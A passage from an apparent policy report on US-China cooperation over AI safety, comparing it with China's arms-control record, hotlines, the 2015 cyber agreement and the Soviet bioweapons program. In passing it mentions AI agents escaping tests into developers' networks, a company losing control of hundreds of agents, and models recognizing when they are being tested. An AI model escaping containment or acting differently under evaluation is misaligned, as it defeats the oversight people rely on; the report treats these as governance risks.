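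Hardening and restraint can therefore work together. If a developer tests a model before release and finds that it is unusually good at breaking into networks, the developer can give defenders a few months' warning, as Glasswing was designed to do. But the warning only helps defenders who can get access to the model, or at least to its findings, and Chinese defenders could not.

A badly designed restriction can leave networks less secure. Fortune (2026) reports that the June export order, which led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, came after Glasswing had reached institutions in allied countries such as Japan and South Korea. Scientific American warned that if a political order can withdraw the best tools overnight, defenders outside the United States may turn to weaker tools or to Chinese systems.

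The danger to infrastructure is also a poor argument for slowing AI down, because defenders need capable models. A bank that has just used one model to find hundreds of flaws in its systems will want the next model, if only because its attackers may get it too.

### Damage on the other side of the border

When a country makes its models safer, foreigners benefit as well. A government that thinks only of its own citizens will not count that benefit, so it may refuse a measure that would be worthwhile for the world as a whole.

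Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals misusing a Chinese model would do damage worth 10, of which 2 would fall in China and 8 elsewhere, and that preventing the misuse would cost China 3. If China prevented it, all countries together would be better off by 10 − 3 = 7, but China, acting alone, would lose 3 − 2 = 1. If 5 of the damage fell in China, it would gain 5 − 3 = 2, so it would have enough reason to act. The infrastructure argument therefore depends on how much of the damage falls in the country that has to act. Criminals have some reason to attack countries whose police can't reach them.

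Open-weight models make this problem worse, because a hacker in a third country can run a Chinese model without its developer's knowledge. For example, hackers used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, according to CrowdStrike. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told Infosecurity Magazine that such models are running "well beyond anyone's oversight."

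American open-source models could also endanger China. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the United States places no restrictions on these models, and that the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan encouraged them for their "geostrategic value." If an American company released an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities, criminals could use it against Chinese banks, and Beijing could not make the company take it back.

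Attackers can also use whichever country's model has the loosest safeguards, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage." Suppose both countries have a model that can help with a particular attack. If only the United States makes its model refuse, the attacker switches to the Chinese one, and the American rule prevents little. If China does the same, the attacker has to use something weaker. The benefit of each country's safeguard then depends on the other's, so the situation is more like the assurance game than one in which a safeguard is worth adopting alone.

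This applies only when the two models are about equally capable. While American models are clearly better at finding flaws, American safeguards prevent attacks that no Chinese model could help with. As Chinese models catch up, that protection shrinks and the United States has more reason to care about Chinese safeguards. China's own safeguards protect it only from attacks that use Chinese models, so it benefits from American restraint now, even though it is understandably annoyed at being left out of Glasswing.

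A ban on open-weight releases would also take tools away from defenders, such as the Z.ai model that helped contain the July attack. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure for a ban as a disguised attempt to hold back its AI industry. They would rather the two countries work together to make open models harder to misuse, a technical problem that nobody has solved.

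### Which measures each country has reason to take

The infrastructure argument is strongest for measures that protect the country adopting them regardless of what its rival does. For example, by testing models for hacking ability before release, a government can learn what its own banks and hospitals will soon face, and it can keep the results secret. Containing AI agents also protects the country that does it, because an agent that escapes a test is most likely to reach the developer's own systems and networks in the same country.

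Each government also has good reason to require developers to report serious incidents, since it can't warn its hospitals about an attack it doesn't know about. Without a requirement, a company that has just lost control of hundreds of agents may prefer to investigate quietly. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that both countries would need domestic reporting rules before the incident channel they announced in September could work.

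The case for restricting who can use a model's hacking abilities is also fairly strong. China's tiered-release proposal and Anthropic's handling of Mythos suggest that people in both countries see a reason to do it. Each government can keep the capability for its own agencies, which makes the measure easier to accept. The case is weaker for open-weight models, because the company's home country loses the benefits of a release that is held back, while much of the damage prevented may be abroad. China is more likely to restrict dangerous abilities in those models if it expects the United States to do the same, or if criminals start using them against Chinese targets.

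The argument gives neither country much reason to give up its military hacking tools, and it gives mixed support for slowing AI development. Slower progress would give defenders more time to repair old systems, but only if it also slowed the models available to attackers. If the United States slowed down and China didn't, American banks would have to defend themselves against newer models than they could buy at home.

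## How has China behaved in arms-control agreements?

China rejected almost all arms control in the 1960s. By the late 1990s it had joined most of the major treaties open to it, including one that brings foreign inspectors into its chemical plants. It has never accepted a limit on how many nuclear weapons it may have.

### From rejection to membership

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground. China called the treaty a fraud. The three signatories already had nuclear weapons and could go on testing underground, while China was still preparing its first bomb, which it tested above ground in October 1964.

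Beijing had some reason for its suspicion. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that President Kennedy hoped a test ban would hold back the Chinese nuclear program. His envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against the program, without success. France, which was also behind the first three nuclear powers, refused to sign the ban too. Chinese officials who now suspect that an AI slowdown is meant to keep China behind can cite Kennedy's aims as a precedent.

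China stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1980 and announced in 1986 that it would not start again. By then it knew how to test underground, so giving up atmospheric tests did little to limit its weapons program. It still hasn't signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans atmospheric tests, but it has followed the treaty's terms for more than four decades.

Until 1971, the government in Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations, which kept Beijing out of many negotiations. China began to join them in the 1980s, when it wanted foreign trade and technology. Swaine and Johnston (1999), in *China and Arms Control Institutions*, estimated that in 1970 China had signed 10 to 20 percent of the arms-control agreements open to it, and that by 1996 it had signed 85 to 90 percent.

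| Agreement | Opened for signature | What China did | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Never signed; ended atmospheric tests in 1980 | Other countries can detect atmospheric tests from afar |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Joined in 1992 | China chooses which civilian nuclear sites to offer for inspection |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Joined in 1984 | No inspectors |
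| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Signed in 1993, ratified in 1997 | International inspections |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1996 | Signed in 1996, has not ratified | Worldwide sensors; inspections only once the treaty takes effect |

The Biological Weapons Convention required little of China, which said it had no such weapons. China gained from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which formally recognized it as a nuclear-weapon state without requiring it to give up any weapons. Beijing had long called the treaty discriminatory because it lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other members to acquire them. But China is one of the five, because it tested a bomb before the treaty's cutoff date of January 1967. China also faced being the only one of the five outside the treaty, since France, the other holdout, had announced in 1991 that it would join.

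The Chemical Weapons Convention was more demanding. China declared former production sites and has since accepted hundreds of inspections. China also had a particular reason to join, because the convention obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

China joined the two older treaties many years late, but it took part in negotiating the chemical convention and the comprehensive test ban, and signed each on the day it opened for signature.

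### The test ban

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, is the most useful comparison for a limit on AI development because it restricted China more than it restricted stronger nuclear powers. The United States had carried out 1,030 tests and the Soviet Union 715. China carried out 45 between 1964 and 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

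Weapons designers use data from old tests to check that aging warheads still work and to build the computer simulations that partly replace testing. American designers had far more of this data than Chinese designers, who also still wanted smaller warheads for new missiles. A test ban would make those warheads harder to develop.

Negotiations opened in Geneva in 1994, and China kept testing while they went on. It wanted an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers might use to dig canals, but dropped that demand in June 1996. It also fought with the United States over inspections. The United States wanted each inspection to go ahead unless members voted to stop it, and wanted to be able to use intelligence from its satellites to justify a request. China feared that the United States would use such requests to spy on it. The final text requires at least 30 of the 51 members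 of the treaty's executive council to approve an inspection, which was close to what China wanted. In return, China accepted that a request could draw on national intelligence.

China carried out its last announced nuclear test on July 29, 1996, and began a testing moratorium the next day. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on September 24, the same day as the United States.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, including China and the United States. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and China's legislature has not approved it either. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), nuclear powers keep to it voluntarily. China's formal commitment to the treaty is therefore about the same as that of the United States.

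### Why did China sign?

The best-known explanation of China's growing participation in arms control comes from the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston. His *Learning versus Adaptation* (1996) distinguishes between learning, in which leaders change their minds about what makes their country secure, and adaptation, in which they keep the same aims but change their tactics. Johnston thought China's participation was mostly adaptation. In his view, China's leaders still cared about relative power, but they had found that they could join many agreements with little sacrifice and that staying out could damage China's image.

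That article appeared before China signed the test ban, which was harder to explain because signing hurt China militarily. In *Social States* (2008), Johnston argued that the United States had not threatened or rewarded China enough to account for the signature, and he didn't think Chinese leaders had come to believe that the ban would make them safer. He attributed the decision to social influence, meaning that governments want approval from other governments and want to avoid disgrace, even when no material penalty follows. Most of the world wanted a test ban in 1996, including the developing countries that China claimed to speak for.

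A simpler explanation is that China had finished its tests. Russia, the United States and Britain had all stopped testing by the end of 1992, but China kept testing through nearly four more years of criticism until it had what it needed. If its leaders had cared above all about image, they would have stopped sooner. India's behavior also suggests that what a country must give up by joining matters a great deal. It faced similar pressure but blocked the treaty in Geneva in August 1996 and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

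China gave up little militarily by signing, but that alone doesn't explain why it signed. It could have stopped testing without promising anything, as it had in effect done with atmospheric tests in 1980. Signing a permanent ban made it harder to resume testing later. The most plausible explanation is that China signed out of concern for its image, but waited until the ban would do little to limit its military.

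Concern for its image does not always lead China to join a popular treaty. In 1997, more than 120 countries signed a treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, but China, the United States and Russia did not. Refusing such a treaty is much less embarrassing when other major powers also refuse.

Evan Medeiros puts more weight on American pressure in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), a study of China's policies on the spread of weapons. His evidence mostly concerns exports. In 1997, China promised to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran, and the Clinton administration then allowed a long-blocked agreement on civilian nuclear trade with China to take effect. In 2000, China promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The United States waived sanctions and said it would resume processing licenses to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets.

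China complied unevenly with these export promises. In the mid-1990s, after China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Chinese company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for uranium centrifuges. China promised in May 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors, and the United States dropped its threat of sanctions. The United States kept penalizing Chinese companies for missile-related sales long after the 2000 promise. Still, Chinese policy changed considerably. By most accounts, China helped Pakistan design a bomb in the early 1980s, but two decades later it had national laws controlling the export of nuclear and missile technology.

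American pressure therefore seems to have at least partly limited what Chinese companies sold abroad. There is much less evidence that it ever persuaded Beijing to limit its own weapons.

### The limit China refuses

For decades, China kept about 200 nuclear warheads, far fewer than the United States or the Soviet Union. It has roughly tripled that number to about 620, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up*. China is also increasing its underground missile silos from 20 to at least 350. China has never accepted a treaty limit on its nuclear forces, so this buildup does not violate one.

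China has less motive to accept limits because the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 nuclear warheads each, according to AP's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda*. Beijing's standard position is that the two larger powers should make deep cuts first. Washington has tried to bring China into three-way talks since Trump's first term. When Trump raised the idea with Xi in September 2026, Xi again pointed to the larger American and Russian arsenals, an American official told CNN (*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race*).

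China held one round of arms-control talks with the United States, in November 2023. It suspended the talks in July 2024, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan, even though the talks threatened none of its weapons. A separate dispute over Taiwan or chips could interrupt talks on AI in the same way.

China's position softened slightly on November 19, 2026, when Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen. They agreed to hold "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons," in the words of Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration sets no limits or dates. But Xi's statement did not repeat China's demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

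That morning, Trump had told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. If he described their offer accurately, China would accept having far fewer warheads than the United States, which would still have around 3,000. No Chinese official has confirmed such an offer, and Trump called the cut "a hard thing to do."

Others read the summit less hopefully. The Hindustan Times commentary argues that China won't negotiate until it catches up with the United States and Russia, perhaps around 2035. Each of them keeps roughly 1,780 warheads ready for use. Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, accuses Beijing of winning concessions by promising talks and threatening to leave them. The 2024 suspension fits that accusation. It's too early to say whether Xi's omission means anything, because the new dialogue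 has produced no results.

China is more willing to take steps that reduce misunderstanding without reducing its forces. China and Russia have agreed to warn each other before certain missile launches. China also voluntarily notified the United States and other countries before submarine missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among China, the United States and Russia, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda*.

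Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, argues that growing gaps in perception shape the U.S.-China nuclear relationship more than deliberate design does. If he is right, part of the arms race resembles the assurance game, and better information could help. It would not help much if China is building weapons mainly to deter the United States from defending Taiwan, which is the view in the Hindustan Times commentary.

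### Has China cheated?

The most serious recent accusation concerns the test ban. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms-control official, told a conference in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and had hidden it by "decoupling," or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China called the claims "outright lies," NPR reported in *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026).

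Eleven days later, another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, released some evidence. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away, at Lop Nur, China's main nuclear test site. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

Outside experts were much less sure. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organization that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR that the pattern of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural event was still possible. The international body that runs the station had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart and couldn't determine their cause. As of mid-February, no other government had confirmed the American claim, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by the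 Polish research institute PISM.

American officials later put the explosion at 10 tons of TNT, the Arms Control Association reports in *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). That is less than a thousandth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Tests that small are hard to detect. To get better at detecting them, the United States set off conventional explosives underground on September 30, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*.

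Each government's account is open to doubt. The State Department said in 2019 that China had "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments the year before, but it did not find a violation. Its April 2025 compliance report did not mention the alleged 2020 test, TWZ notes in *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. The accusation came about four months after Trump said that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with China and Russia, a remark quoted in CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. China says that Washington is inventing a pretext for its own tests. But China would deny a secret test whether or not it had carried one out, and it has been digging new tunnels at Lop Nur.

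Part of the dispute may be over what counts as an explosion. The arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis told NPR that the treaty does not define the word, and that China and Russia may think the treaty permits very small chain reactions. Yeaw says the nuclear powers all agreed during the negotiations that it does not permit them. An AI agreement would depend on vaguer terms than "explosion," such as "dangerous capability."

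If the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were in force, the United States could ask for an inspection at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. In October, CNN reported that the two governments had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, and one of its sources said China had raised the idea first. Senior Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association's magazine a few days later. No visit had taken place by early December.

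The United States also says in its compliance reports that China had a biological weapons program before 1984 and has not shown that the program ended. China says it never had one. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors who could settle the dispute. Governments tried for years to add a system of checks, but the Bush administration rejected the draft in 2001.

American accusations have been wrong before. In 1993, the United States said that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia that September, with American experts present, and found no such ingredients. Chinese officials still bring the case up.

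There is fairly good public evidence that China or its companies broke some export promises in the 1990s, but the evidence about nuclear testing and biological weapons is inconclusive. China has plainly kept the test ban's main commitment, since its rivals could easily detect a full-size nuclear test and have found none since 1996. The record doesn't support the view that China signs treaties only to ignore them.

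### Ozone: paid to join, then caught

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 provides an unusually clear example of China joining an agreement, violating it and then correcting the violation, although it isn't an arms-control treaty. It requires countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. One of these chemicals, CFC-11, was widely used to make insulating foam.

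China did not join the Montreal Protocol at first. It had barely begun to sell refrigerators to its huge population, and substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals they used cost more. Rich countries had also caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. In June 1990, members agreed to set up a fund to pay poorer countries the extra cost of switching. China joined the treaty a year later and became the fund's largest recipient. The treaty also gave developing countries about ten more years to comply.

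By 2010, all production of CFC-11 for uses such as foam should have stopped. But *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka and colleagues, 2018) reported that emissions had risen by about 25 percent after 2012. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies, and several admitted using the banned gas because it was cheaper. Rigby and colleagues (2019) used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan, along with wind patterns, to trace the gas. They attributed at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

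Beijing at first said its inspectors had found only small illegal operations. It then tightened inspections, prosecuted offenders and expanded its monitoring. Park and colleagues (2021) found that emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their earlier level by 2019.

The companies were breaking Chinese law as well as the treaty, and there is no good evidence that the national government wanted them to. Local officials weren't enforcing what Beijing had promised. The same could easily happen with AI, where a ministry might sincerely require tests that some developers fake or skip.

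Foreign scientists published evidence on CFC-11 that other scientists could check, and it pointed to particular provinces. On the nuclear test at Lop Nur, the United States has published only a weak signal from one station. Beijing could also shut down foam factories without losing much, whereas admitting a secret nuclear test would be humiliating.

### How far the record applies to AI

In most of these cases, China joined when membership required it to give up little or brought a specific benefit, such as recognized nuclear status or money for new factories. It resisted rules that would have locked it into an inferior position. The main exception is the comprehensive test ban, though China finished a series of tests before signing it.

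A rule against models that help people make nerve agents or pathogens would resemble the chemical and biological weapons conventions in denying China little that it wants. But while a chemical weapons plant has no good purpose, a model's knowledge of viruses can also help people design vaccines, so a developer has to decide which uses to block. China would give up some useful capability if the rule also blocked legitimate uses.

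The Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to an agreement under which the United States and China keep dangerous AI capabilities for themselves and away from terrorists and criminals. China accepted that kind of inequality when it was one of the countries allowed to keep nuclear weapons. But a country that wants a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make, while anyone can copy an open-weight model. China also gains goodwill in developing countries by giving its models away, and it would lose some of that goodwill under a treaty that reserved the best models for two powers.

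A general slowdown in AI development most resembles the nuclear test ban, but the differences between the two mostly make China less likely to agree to a slowdown. China could stop testing in 1996 because its weapons could already deter an attack, and a slightly better warhead would have added little. It is hard to see when China would consider its AI good enough, since each improvement can bring more revenue and more military uses. China's recent nuclear buildup suggests that even its view of how many nuclear weapons are enough can change.

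China also faces much less social pressure over AI than it did in 1996, when most governments supported the treaty and the other four recognized nuclear powers were ready to sign it. No AI treaty has comparable support, and Trump opposes strict rules even at home. If China refused a slowdown today, many other countries would too. Pressure might work better for testing and incident reporting, especially if developing countries began to ask for them.

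The ozone fund worked because cheap substitutes existed and rich countries were willing to pay for them. Nobody has a safe substitute for a frontier model, and China is no longer poor. The United States could offer something other than money, but China would have to value that offer more than what it gave up by adopting the safety measure.

Finally, there may be far less time to agree on AI rules than there was for these treaties. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty 24 years after it opened and the biological convention after 12. China signed the test ban at once, but it had taken more than two years to negotiate, and by then governments had been discussing one for four decades. If AI's most dangerous capabilities are only a year or two away, a treaty that China eventually joins could arrive too late to help. China's quick signatures in the 1990s suggest that the United States would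 save time by drafting any AI rules with China rather than asking it to accept finished American ones.

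## Have safety arrangements between rival powers worked?

Rival powers have also made more modest arrangements that do not limit their arsenals but are meant to prevent accidents, crises or one kind of attack. Some of these lasted for decades because both sides kept using them. The Soviet Union cheated on another, a ban on biological weapons that nobody could verify. The United States and China have tried several such arrangements, but have often lost contact during crises.

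### Hotlines and rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried typed messages rather than voices, which gave each leader time to think and reduced the risk of a bad translation. Neither government promised to use the line or to tell the truth on it.

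The United States and the Soviet Union first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier planes toward it. President Johnson told Moscow over the line that the planes were going to help the ship, since the Soviets might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. Two days later, the Soviet premier used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. The hotline let each government learn quickly what the other was doing and why, though it didn't make either one friendlier.

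The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and some collided. The two navies promised to keep a safe distance, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships, and to warn each other of dangerous exercises. The agreement didn't limit how many ships either country could have or where they could sail.

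Compliance was easy to check because captains could see whether another ship had cut across their path. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 damaged many other contacts. By most accounts, serious incidents became much less common. But the agreement couldn't settle political disputes. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed.

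The United States and China have set up similar arrangements but have used them much less reliably. In 1998, they agreed to a direct line between their presidents and regular talks about safety at sea. On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island. The presidents did not use their line, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

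A telephone link between the two defense ministries followed in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. It had already canceled several kinds of military talks in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Xi agreed to restore military contacts when he met President Biden in November 2023.

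There are at least two explanations for China's silence. One is that Chinese officers can't speak for their government until senior leaders have decided what to say, which may take days. Another is that Beijing deliberately withholds contact. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared crisis lines to a seatbelt for a speeding driver. On this view, American planes and ships shouldn't be so close to China's coast, and a hotline makes it safer for them to keep coming.

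The second explanation is less of a problem for AI accidents. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, China would want to know at once whether someone had sent it. Beijing would have less reason to refuse a call than it did just after the Americans shot down its balloon. The first explanation would still apply, and agents can do a lot of damage while officials spend hours looking for someone with the authority to answer. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 therefore needs technical staff on both sides who can exchange facts without waiting for a political decision.

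### The 2015 cyber agreement

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to gain an economic advantage. The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime and to hold regular talks between ministers.

The promise was narrow. It allowed ordinary espionage, so a Chinese agency could still hack the Pentagon, and an American agency could still hack China's defense ministry. The word "knowingly" also let a government say that hackers had acted without its approval.

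The agreement had no inspectors, but security companies could see some of what was happening on their customers' networks. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American company FireEye, reviewed the activity of 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating in China or supporting the Chinese state. It counted 262 break-ins since early 2013, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries, according to The Diplomat's *Are Chinese Cyberattacks Against US Targets in Decline?* (2016). FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

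Security executives and government advisers concluded that China seemed to be keeping its promise, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). But the timing makes it hard to tell how much the promise contributed to the decline in espionage, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The steepest drop came in the summer of 2015, as the two governments prepared for Xi's visit, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.

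FireEye offered several explanations. Xi was reorganizing the military, bringing its hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Security researchers had also embarrassed China by publishing details of its operations, including in a 2013 report that traced years of corporate theft to one army unit. Then the United States indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and in April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions against foreign hackers. In the weeks before Xi's visit, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to sanction Chinese companies.

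If the military reforms were the main cause of the decline, Xi promised something he already wanted, which would fit much of China's treaty record. If the threat of sanctions mattered more, Washington got Beijing to restrain its own agencies, and not just Chinese exporters. The sharp fall just before the summit is evidence for the sanctions threat, but the earlier decline suggests that the threat wasn't the only cause.

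FireEye's figures are also limited because they include only the break-ins it detected, and hackers who had just read a detailed account of their methods had good reason to hide better. The figures also include break-ins in which the hackers weren't after trade secrets. Will Glass, an analyst at FireEye, told FCW that China was not necessarily "packing up and going home." Even after the agreement, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

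American officials later said that the thefts had resumed. In December 2018, the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking technology companies around the world in association with China's security ministry, and officials said that China had broken its 2015 promise, which China denied. By then the two countries were in a trade war. The United States had already put tariffs on about half of what it bought from China, so a threat of more economic penalties would have been less persuasive.

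The agreement probably reduced theft for a few years and required almost nothing of the United States. It also shows that China can change its behavior within months when the forbidden act is specific, outsiders can see it and a penalty is imminent. A promise not to let Chinese AI models carry out attacks on hospitals could meet these three conditions, while a promise to develop AI "responsibly" would meet none of them.

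### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, promising never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. Within about two years, it had created Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise while developing weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people and was far larger than the one before the ban.

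The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so a member that suspects another of cheating can only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that plausible. The truth came out gradually, after a senior scientist from Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons organization, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

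Some Soviet officials seem to have believed the United States was cheating too. But President Nixon had given up biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty existed, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. His advisers thought nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and that biological weapons were unreliable and easy for poorer countries to copy.

The American decision was therefore unilateral. Soviet cheating increased the danger to Americans, but the United States would hardly have been safer with anthrax bombs of its own. A rival's cheating is a reason to improve defenses and intelligence, but it doesn't make such a measure a mistake. The same would be true if the United States tested whether its AI models could help people make pathogens while China only pretended to test its own. It would be much worse if China secretly broke an agreement to slow down AI development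 together, because the United States would have given up something it needed.

The case also shows that people can hide dangerous work when it looks like ordinary work. A vaccine plant and a biological weapons plant use much of the same equipment. Similarly, developers can use the same chips, and often the same methods, to make an AI model safer or more dangerous.

### Locks for a rival's weapons

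A government can also make its rival's weapons safer. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent anyone without the code from setting off the weapon. American officials realized that the United States would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too, because a rogue Soviet officer could start a nuclear war as easily as an American one.

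The United States therefore shared the basic ideas with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this was possible. Both governments saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

China asked for the same help two decades later. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. His hosts asked about PALs, and he took the request back to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026). Agnew thought the refusal was very shortsighted.

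The legal argument is debatable. The treaty forbids nuclear powers from handing over nuclear weapons or helping non-nuclear countries build them, but China had been a nuclear power since 1964 and was asking for a lock. The officials may still have had a practical worry, because later PALs were built deep into the weapon and explaining how to install one could mean discussing how the weapon worked.

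*Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, uses these cases to explain when governments share safety technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes its conclusion that a government can easily share a simple idea, but sharing a complex technology takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing secrets. An AI developer could likewise tell a rival in a paragraph that models sometimes recognize when someone is testing them, but helping the rival build a tamper-proof off switch into its chips would require engineers from both countries to discuss how those chips work.

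### The laboratory exchanges

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tried to build that kind of trust with Chinese weapons scientists. His account is firsthand, but he was one of the program's main advocates.

He had practical reasons for concern. In 1994, he found that security for nuclear materials at a civilian institute in Beijing was lax or nonexistent. He and his colleagues also concluded that China relied more on careful handling than on design to keep its warheads safe. An accidental blast in one part of a warhead's conventional explosive might therefore have set off a nuclear explosion.

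The State Department authorized exchanges between the two countries' laboratories in July 1994. Hecker wanted to start with basic science and work up to the safety of warheads. Washington, worried about espionage, limited the program to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear materials. In June 1998, the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear materials.

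That was the high point. The same year, a House committee led by Christopher Cox began investigating whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. It then turned to espionage at the nuclear laboratories and concluded that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American warheads. After the accusations became public in early 1999, American officials and members of Congress discouraged contact, and China cut its ties with the laboratories.

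A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secret design information by spying, and thought that the information had probably sped up Chinese work. But it found that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also advised the government to assess the value of scientific contacts before giving them up. Hecker writes that Congress ignored that advice. Nobody has shown that the exchanges were the source of the stolen secrets.

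Both governments later wanted to resume their cooperation but could not agree on the wording of a letter. In 2004, Hecker learned that General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, wanted Washington to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Bush administration officials could agree that it had been legal, but after the Cox accusations they would not call it mutually beneficial. The accusations had also humiliated Qian and his colleagues, because many Chinese people now believed that their famous weapons scientists were thieves.

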